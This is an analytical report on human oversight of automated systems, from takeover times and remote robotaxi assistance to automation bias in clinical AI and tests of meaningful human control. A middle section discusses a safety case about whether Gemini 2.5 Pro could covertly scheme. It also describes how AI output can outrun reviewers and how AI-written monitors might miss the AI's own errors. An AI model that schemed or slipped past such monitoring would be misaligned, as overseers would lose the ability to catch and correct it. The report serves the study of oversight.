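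Real takeover times have a slow tail. Eriksson and Stanton reported in 2017 that takeovers in non-critical situations lasted from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and argued that researchers should publish the whole distribution. Nobody was in danger, so the slowest drivers might have moved faster in an emergency. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the average takeover time and the spread rise together (a correlation of 0.82). So conditions that slow the typical driver, such as holding a phone, tend to produce more very slow takeovers.

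Experiments measure this tail poorly because they are small. Many of the 129 studies had about 20 participants. If one driver in 20 is dangerously slow, more than a third of 20-person experiments will include no such driver (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Showing that fewer than 1% of takeovers exceed the time budget takes about 300 trials without a late takeover.

Level 3 cars, which let the driver stop watching the road, have to allow for drivers who are slow to take over. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the main international rule for such systems, a car that signals its driver to take over normally has to wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to bring itself to a stop. This is more than three times the average takeover time of 2.8 seconds in studies of level 3 and above. It also agrees fairly well with two earlier reviews. According to one, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted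 driver, and according to the other, 10 seconds is generally adequate.

Ten seconds won't be enough for everyone, so the regulation doesn't depend on the driver responding. If nobody takes over, the car must stop by itself, and it must deal with imminent collisions without waiting for the driver. The supervisor of a level 2 car may get no warning, and has no backup like this unless the manufacturer has built one.

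### Supervising from another building

Moving the supervisor out of the car adds delay, because video has to reach the supervisor and an instruction has to travel back. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. If the delay is the same in both directions, a car at 30 mph travels four metres during the round trip to staff in the United States and nearly seven for staff abroad.

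*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven American companies, found average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds and worst-case delays of up to 500 milliseconds. No federal rule limits these delays. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This applies mainly to people who steer or brake remotely, which every company except Tesla says its staff don't do. Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

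Even half a second is short compared with the time a person needs to understand a strange scene. A lost connection is worse, because it removes the supervisor altogether. Several companies told the senator's office that their cars are designed to get to a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they can't reach a human in time. That design is sensible, but it depends on the car, so the safety case needs evidence that the car can do this without help.

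Most remote staff aren't supervisors in the relevant sense. Waymo, for example, says its remote assistants do not continuously monitor the cars. They respond to requests from the software, which can use or reject their advice. A safety case should therefore not rely on the assistants to catch failures that the software doesn't detect, because it won't request help with those.

Two incidents investigated by the NTSB show what the job involves. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. These actions were useful but came too late to prevent the crash.

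In the other case, in Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped near a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, the NTSB reports. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. But the car had been standing still until the assistant told it, in effect, that it could go. In the formula for the harm rate, this error belongs with the harm that supervisors cause by intervening. As the senator's report points out, it also casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

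### One person, many machines

Remote work is attractive because one person can help many machines. Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle the fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of military drones, give the usual formula:

> fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can run alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person needs to correct it. If a machine runs alone for 30 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, it uses two minutes of the supervisor's time in every 32, so one person can handle 32 / 2 = 16 machines.

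With 16 machines the supervisor is busy all the time, and machines avoid waiting only if each one asks for help at the exact moment the previous one is finished. Real requests arrive irregularly, so some machines have to wait. The table shows averages when running times vary randomly around 30 minutes, helping times vary randomly around two minutes, and the supervisor takes requests in order.

| Machines | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before help starts |
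|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 8 seconds |
| 5 | 31% | 36 seconds |
| 11 | 64% | 2.3 minutes |
| 16 | 86% | 5.4 minutes |

The supervisor of 16 machines is now idle 14% of the time, because machines waiting in the queue don't generate new requests. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. That suggests a limit of around 11 or 12 machines in this example, even if waiting does no harm.

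For a moving car, waiting usually does harm. Even the eight seconds in the top row is far more than the cyclist has. Fan-out is a useful measure only for machines that recognise when they need help and can wait for it safely. A level 2 car can't be left alone, so its neglect time is zero and its fan-out is 1. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, also conclude that in ordinary driving a person cannot drive more than one car at once.

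The formula also tends to overestimate how many machines a supervisor can handle, because interaction time grows with the number of machines. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which machine needs attention, remembering what that machine was doing, solving its problem and giving it a command. The first two steps take longer when there are more machines. The researchers also had trouble measuring neglect time. When they let simulated robots run until the robots got stuck, they overestimated how long users would leave the robots alone, partly because users didn't trust the robots and stepped in early.

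Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the formula:

> fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the example, an average wait of three minutes reduces the fan-out from 16 to 30 / (2 + 3) + 1 = 7. Machines wait partly because they are queuing for the supervisor's attention and partly because the supervisor hasn't realised they need help. Cummings and Mitchell estimated both kinds of delay by having people supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Including the delays cut the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, mainly because supervisors lost track of what was going on. In a highly automated version, where people only had to deal with exceptions, the cut was still 36%. These percentages are specific to that simulation, but they show why a company shouldn't use the simple formula to staff its control room. Cummings and Mitchell present even the corrected figure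 as an upper limit.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. If all the cars were on the road and each request took 30 seconds, one assistant could handle 43 cars only if the average car ran for at least 21 minutes between requests. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because all seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their cars send requests.

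#### The San Francisco blackout

A single event can make many cars need help at once, but the calculations so far treat the machines as independent. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but also produced a spike in requests and a backlog that added to the congestion.

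Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. The requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service 55 minutes later. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark signals. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually continued by itself. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had to move.

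The blackout also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block roads in an earthquake or fire. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who handle each car separately may answer the requests in the wrong order, since a blocked car can't move until the one blocking it has.

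A company that staffs for the average number of requests will be short of people when something goes wrong across the whole city. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests, and now sends its cars information about power outages so that they make fewer requests. The second measure shortens the queue by leaving more decisions to the software. That may well be safe, but the evidence has to come from the software's record at junctions where the traffic lights are out.

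### When the output outruns the reader

A stalled taxi waits for an answer, but many AI systems keep working whether or not anyone has checked what they did. Suppose an AI system writes a change to a company's software every five minutes, and an engineer needs 30 minutes to review one. In an eight-hour day, the system makes 96 changes and the engineer reviews 16. The other 80 either go into use without a review or join a queue that grows by 80 every day.

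This problem is central to an objection that outside reviewers raised against a safety case Google DeepMind published in 2025. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used internally, could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers don't want. Part of the argument compares the model to an employee. Ordinary oversight has prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need to hide its actions as well as the best humans can. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini could not.

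Barrett and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the comparison with employees is weak. AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale than people, and produce more than people can realistically review. Many copies of one model can also make the same mistake at once, as the taxis did when they all needed help on the same evening. The reviewers add that the safety case doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or how they would shut the model down. Without those details, nobody can work out whether the oversight fits the time budget.

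They also dispute that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm even when no AI is involved. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second, and lost over $460 million. The activity was not hidden, but the firm did not stop it quickly enough to prevent the loss.

DeepMind had anticipated much of the objection. In its safety case, it listed the speed and scale of AI, and the economic pressure to supervise AI less closely than people, among the ways the argument could fail, but it expected the conclusion to hold for the near future. The company had a chance to comment on a draft of the review and does not appear to have published a reply. The reviewers did not measure how well DeepMind's staff catch errors, so they showed that the premise about oversight lacked support rather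 than that it was false. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. A list of unresolved weaknesses is reasonable in research, but before deployment somebody would have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

If an AI system acts faster than its reviewers can check, the company can make it wait for approval, which gives reviewers enough time but sacrifices most of the system's speed. The company can instead review a random sample. In the example above, the engineer sees one change in six and therefore misses at least 83% of the dangerous ones, so sampling reduces risk by a factor of 1.2 at best.

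Choosing the right changes to review works much better. Suppose an automatic filter picks out the riskiest sixth of changes, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones. If the engineer catches 90% of the dangerous changes that reach review, the two together stop 81% of all dangerous changes and reduce risk by a factor of about 5. But most of that protection depends on the filter, which is also software and needs its own evidence. Barrett and colleagues point out that AI systems may help write the monitors and logging tools that oversee them. A filter built that way may miss the same changes that the AI got wrong, so the engineer would never see them.

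## Judging whether an AI decision is wrong

A doctor whose software suggests diagnoses generally sees every suggestion and has time to think about it. The doctor is already looking at the case, so noticing and reacting quickly matter much less than they do for a driver supervising an automated car. But the doctor still has to tell wrong suggestions from right ones, which often look alike.

Reviewers make two opposite mistakes. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. Aviation researchers described it first, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. The other is rejecting good advice, which several radiology societies call "algorithmic aversion" in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. The formula for the harm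 rate counts following wrong advice as a miss and rejecting right advice as harm from a needless intervention.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research showing that novices tend to follow AI advice too often and experts tend to reject it too often. A hospital has to help both groups trust the AI in the right cases, because telling all staff to trust it more, or less, can't fix both problems.

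### What experts do with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that appeared to come from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

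| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the advice was right | Rated correctly when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists still missed more than half of the errors. A safety analysis based on these figures could count the radiologists as reducing risk by a factor of about 1.8. But all the readings came with advice, so nobody knows how many of those 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged without it. A wrong rating also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer.

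*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI, which the mammography experiment does not. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI had flagged a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the AI's mark. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 of 30 for very experienced readers. This is encouraging evidence that expertise can protect against false alarms, but it comes from only nine people.

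Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

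Physicians given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group given flawed recommendations. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the flawed advice did no harm in those cases, it lowered scores by about 28 points in the other three. Only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. This trial had no unaided group either, so some of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm from bad advice.

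Whether bad advice caused an error matters less for a safety case than for psychology. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports a dermatology task in which professionals were right 51.0% of the time on their own and 43.9% of the time after misleading advice on the same cases. Out of 100 wrong recommendations, about 56 ended in a wrong answer, but 49 would have done so without any advice. A psychologist studying automation bias is interested in the other seven, but a safety case has to count all 56, because patients are harmed whether or not the advice caused the error.

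Doctors can also improve on bad advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A panel of five experts had scored every possible treatment beforehand. The physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time when working alone and 56.3% of the time when they had a recommendation from a real AI system. Had they always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time.

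The physicians often chose a treatment one step away from the AI's, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and more often when the recommendation was poor. This shows that experts don't always defer to bad advice. Some wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient, but the improvement over working alone was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that bad advice helps. The physicians also chose the AI's exact plan more often than they would have on their own (26.8% against 8.0%), and this shift was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones.

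People may defer to advice from other people as well as from machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Inaccurate advice made people less accurate whichever label it carried. A hospital that adds a second doctor to check the first should therefore consider whether the second doctor sees the first one's answer.

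Software engineers do the same task, but faster, when an AI agent asks for permission to run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues for replacing most of these requests with an automated check. It reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and that paid testers in a controlled study caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

### Better than the human, worse than the machine

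Supervision is supposed to combine the strengths of human and machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether it does by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the human saw the AI's output and made the final decision.

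On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The result depended heavily on which one that was:

- If the human was better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the human.
- If the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 standard deviations.

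One of the pooled studies shows both patterns. Its AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Across the pooled studies, combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone when people had to choose between set options, as a reviewer usually does. They did significantly better when people were creating something, such as text or images.

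The experiments predate today's AI systems, but better AI makes the unfavourable case more common. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

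In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (October 2026) had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 ear images alone, then again three months later with an AI's answers in front of them. With the AI's help, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 86.6% among junior residents, from 65.0% to 93.8% among senior residents, and from 78.7% to 89.7% among professors. Every group was still less accurate than the AI alone, which got the main diagnosis right in 95 of the images.

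Thirteen clinicians each saw the AI's five wrong answers, so they had 65 chances to correct it. The published counts imply that they reached the right diagnosis in 33 to 38 of those. They also gave a wrong diagnosis about 100 times when the AI was right. They made 129 errors in 1,300 diagnoses, about twice as many as the AI would have made without them.

The professors were the most likely to reject the AI's answer when it differed from their original diagnosis, doing so in 34% of such cases, compared with 16% for senior residents. When both groups had the AI's help, the senior residents were more accurate than the professors. The test probably made the AI look better than it is, because the researchers had excluded every image on which their two reference experts disagreed. The clinicians also took a median of three seconds per image and saw no patient. Someone with more time and a medical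 history might catch more of the AI's errors and introduce fewer of their own.

### A thousand cases

The effect of a reviewer depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer corrects, and how many of its right answers the reviewer overrules. Here are four invented examples, each with 1,000 cases:

| AI errors | Share corrected | Share of right answers overruled | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
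|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 4% | 120 | 32 | 112 |
| 50 | 60% | 4% | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| 50 | 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 50 | 20% | 2% | 10 | 19 | 59 |

In the top row, the reviewer removes nearly half of a mediocre AI's errors. In the next row, the AI is better and the reviewer is unchanged, but the review adds more errors than it corrects. An analyst who looked only at the 40% miss rate would credit the reviewer with reducing risk by a factor of 2.5.

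Review reduces the number of errors only if

> AI error rate × share corrected > AI accuracy × share of right answers overruled

If an AI is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer corrects 60% of its errors, the reviewer will introduce more errors than they correct if they overrule more than about 3% of its right answers. If the AI improves to one error in 100, that limit falls to 0.6%. A doctor's needless interventions are also harder to spot than a driver's, because each one looks like independent judgement.

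The table gives all errors equal weight, but missing a tumour is usually much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. A doctor who overrules the AI only to investigate further can therefore make more errors than the AI and still prevent harm. A hospital could let doctors overrule the AI freely when they want to be more cautious, and require a second opinion before anyone dismisses a warning.

An AI that is better on average may be worse in the cases where doctors most want help. Before their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues compared their system's recommendations with the treatment 6,928 patients had received. They estimated that following the AI would have led to better outcomes overall. But for patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, or for whom the workable treatments varied widely, the advantage shrank significantly and may have reversed. A rule that doctors should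 defer to the AI if it is more accurate overall could fail these patients. A safety case needs the accuracy of both the AI and the reviewer for each kind of case, not just overall.

In the bottom row of the table, the reviewer overrules few of the AI's right answers but corrects only a fifth of its errors. This can happen to a capable doctor who tends to be wrong on the same cases as the AI, just as the researcher and the AI assistant overlooked the same hazards.

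There is good evidence that human and AI errors often coincide. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. It looked at cases where one person and an AI had independently given different answers, and at how a second person, also working alone, had answered. The second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, and still agreed 53% of the time when it was wrong. None of these people had seen the AI's answer, so those who agreed with it when it was wrong had made the same mistake independently rather than deferring to it.

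### Explanations

Having an AI explain itself is meant to let a doctor check its reasoning, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a typical result. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a picture showing which parts of the scan had influenced the AI raised accuracy to 88.5%, a further gain that was not statistically significant. American law nonetheless exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations.

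An explanation can clearly show that an AI is wrong and still not help the person relying on it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI advice, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Some then received advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, along with explanations that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Their accuracy fell substantially, and the explanations did not help them recover, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

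More information can persuade people without making them better judges. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people saw advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time, in displays of varying detail. From one display to another, the share of right advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice they overruled fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Overall accuracy still rose from about 62% to 67% because the AI was usually right. A company could truthfully advertise the second display as an improvement, even though people using it caught fewer of the AI's errors, which weakens the safety case for having a human there. People would have reached 75% accuracy by always following the AI. Across the whole experiment, about two thirds of the advice they overruled was right.

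Citations can persuade in the same way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's advice led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers, but also to change 23 right answers to wrong ones. The study planted no errors, so the wrong advice was the kind a real system produces.

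The physicians also rated whether each source supported the AI's answer. When the physician had first been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians whom the AI had already convinced may have been more inclined to see support in its sources. Still, reviewers most need to catch wrong answers that come with plausible citations.

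The best result for explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

| Advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
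| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists were most accurate when GPT-4 showed step-by-step reasoning, but asking it to reason also made its diagnoses slightly better. With this reasoning, the radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often as they did without an explanation. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in an analysis that adjusted for the accuracy of the advice, but the advantage was no longer significant in cases where all three versions of the advice were equally right or wrong. The ranked list is a risky choice for designers because it led the radiologists to follow far more wrong diagnoses, even though it seems to be the kind of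 advice most open to alternatives.

### Confidence displays

An AI can also report how sure it is, so that doctors know which decisions to check more carefully. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from this either. The fault that causes a wrong decision can also make the confidence score wrong.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had more success with a rating that averaged scores from three language models of different families. Their trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the rating for each recommendation, along with a traffic light and ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

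This is a useful gain for the extra computation of running three more models. However, the trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't separate their effects. If the light produced most of the gain, a safety case should attribute much of it to the three models, because they detected the errors and the physician responded to their warning. The developer would then have to show that the models don't tend to make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. A planted error may be easier for other models to spot than one they would make themselves, and a green light on a wrong answer could do as much harm as a convincing citation.

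### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Doctors who commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors worked in this order and still gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the AI contradicted it. We can't tell from this study whether committing first helped, because no doctor in it saw the AI's answer first.

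Berger and colleagues go further and propose never showing anyone the AI's answer. One person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they don't, a second person, working alone, breaks the tie. In simulations on each of the ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and was 4.45 points overall. The method also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons where the AI had explained its advice. The method needs a second reader for between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the task. Reading cases unaided may also slow the loss of skill that comes with relying on AI.

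The averages that Berger and colleagues report make it possible to estimate where the improvement comes from. Out of 100 cases, the AI was wrong in about 23:

| Procedure | AI errors corrected | Right AI answers overruled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| A person decides after seeing the AI's advice | 10 | 14 | 27 |
| Independent judgements and a tie-breaker | 6 | 6 | 23 |

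The tie-breaker improves accuracy by overruling fewer right answers. However, it also corrects fewer of the AI's errors than an ordinary adviser arrangement, with a miss rate of roughly 74% instead of 57%, because the second person so often makes the same mistake as the AI. It therefore suits a hospital that wants the most correct diagnoses, but it weakens a safety case that relies on people to catch the AI's failures.

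A more cautious procedure would be to run another test after every disagreement instead of settling it by a vote. In these datasets, about a third of cases would need an extra test. Even if the tests were perfect, they would catch only 13 of the AI's 23 errors, reducing risk by a factor of about 2.3. In the other 10 cases, the person working alone had made the same mistake as the AI, so there would be no disagreement to investigate.

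## What makes supervision meaningful, and how to test it

Companies and legislators often promise "meaningful" human control over AI without saying what would make it meaningful. Researchers have proposed several definitions. A safety case needs one that an assessor can test a particular supervisor against, and that a supervisor can fail to meet.

### What the supervisor needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person is effective only under four conditions:

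- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does, or what happens as a result.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a response.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which rules out someone who is exhausted, drugged or too bored to concentrate.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

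The conditions help distinguish between accidents in which a trained person was formally in charge. The supervisor in Tempe had a working brake pedal and a clear view of the road, but she was watching television, and better motivation would have helped. It would not have helped the 737 MAX pilots, who were alert and badly wanted to save the aircraft, because misleading alarms hid the cause of the problem.

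A supervisor needs real causal power. A stop button that doesn't work provides none, and neither does a right to object if everyone ignores objections. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to the crash, than those who had one. The experiment concerned how people felt, not how well they supervised, but people who think their actions make no difference have little reason to watch closely.

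According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. So a driver who could not have prevented a crash is not morally responsible for it, even if the licence makes them answerable.

Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much knowledge or power a supervisor needs, because that depends on the use. A supervisor could therefore plausibly meet all four conditions and still miss one failure in five. An assessor can use the conditions to reject a supervisor, but needs other evidence to decide how much risk reduction to credit to one who meets them.

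### Control without a supervisor

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons (*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*). In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people. A system that has done the right thing so far meets this condition only if it would have acted differently had the reasons been different. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did it by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A car can likewise pass every test on familiar streets by relying on irrelevant features of those streets.

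Tracing means that responsibility for what a system does leads back to at least one person who understands the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, the pilot normally defers to the system but can override it. The pilot therefore has a duty to check beforehand, personally or through others, that the system will allow the right action in an emergency. A pilot who can't avoid a collision after skipping this check may be to blame for skipping it. But pilots have to rely on engineers and inspectors, so responsibility may instead lead back to those people. Designers also have to make such checks possible.

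Neither condition requires a supervisor. A driverless taxi could meet both if it responded properly to the reasons of its designers and of the legislators who wrote the traffic rules, and if someone at the company understood it well enough to answer for it. Putting a person behind the wheel doesn't guarantee that either condition is met. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system under meaningful control can pursue bad goals, so this kind of control doesn't prove that a system is safe.

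A system can also respond well to one set of reasons and badly to another. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes immediate reasons, such as the intention to brake now, from more distant ones. A taxi might respond to every press of the pedal and still save a minute every day by driving past a school as pupils leave. A supervisor who judges one manoeuvre at a time would find nothing to correct.

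Researchers have struggled to turn these conditions into measurements. *Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that nobody had yet specified general system properties that would help designers meet the conditions. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' sense of control over a partly automated car with records of how they and the car behaved. Comparing the two is useful because a driver can feel in control of a car that is about to do something the driver can't stop.

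### Who watches what

*Keeping an Eye on AI* is more practical. It judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is close to what a safety case has to show. It also separates three things that people expect from a supervisor, each more demanding than the last:

- **Handover:** the human takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence.
- **Error detection:** the human recognises that the AI is behaving wrongly and decides whether to override it.
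- **Synergy:** the human corrects the AI when it is wrong and trusts it when it is right, to the point where the two together do better than either alone.

A safety case should name the supervisory task it relies on, because evidence that a supervisor can take over when asked doesn't show that they can detect errors. Detecting errors is the hardest part of the job for London's drivers, and an experiment that measures how quickly they respond to a takeover request doesn't test it.

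The framework also divides oversight into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist provides real-time oversight by correcting one patient's report. A designer provides systemic oversight by noticing that the software has become less accurate over several months and retraining it. A compliance officer provides compliance oversight by finding that the software breaks a rule and insisting on a change.

Real-time oversight reduces the harm rate by lowering the miss rate, while the other two mostly lower the AI's own dangerous failure rate. They can also find problems that nobody could see in a single case, such as lower scores for job applicants with a particular accent. But they usually take effect after the first people have been harmed, so a company can't count a monthly review as protection for this month's patients.

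More layers of oversight can also leave gaps. When the researchers applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight and each might leave the work to the other. The air traffic control example has a similar risk, because controllers and their supervisors may not know who is watching the software.

### A checklist that an operator can fail

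All of these accounts agree that having a person present is not enough, and that someone has to understand the system. They differ mainly in where they look: at the supervisor, at everyone who shaped the system, or at the organisation that runs it. An assessor deciding whether a supervisor can stop the next dangerous failure should begin with the supervisor, and can turn the conditions into requirements like these:

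| Requirement | Evidence to ask for | The operator fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Information that doesn't come only from the AI | A list of what the supervisor can see or measure directly | A hazard the AI misses would be invisible to the supervisor too |
| Enough time | Response times for each main kind of failure, including the slowest | Responses come too late more often than the claimed miss rate allows |
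| A working override | Tests of the override while the AI is malfunctioning | The override depends on the part that has failed |
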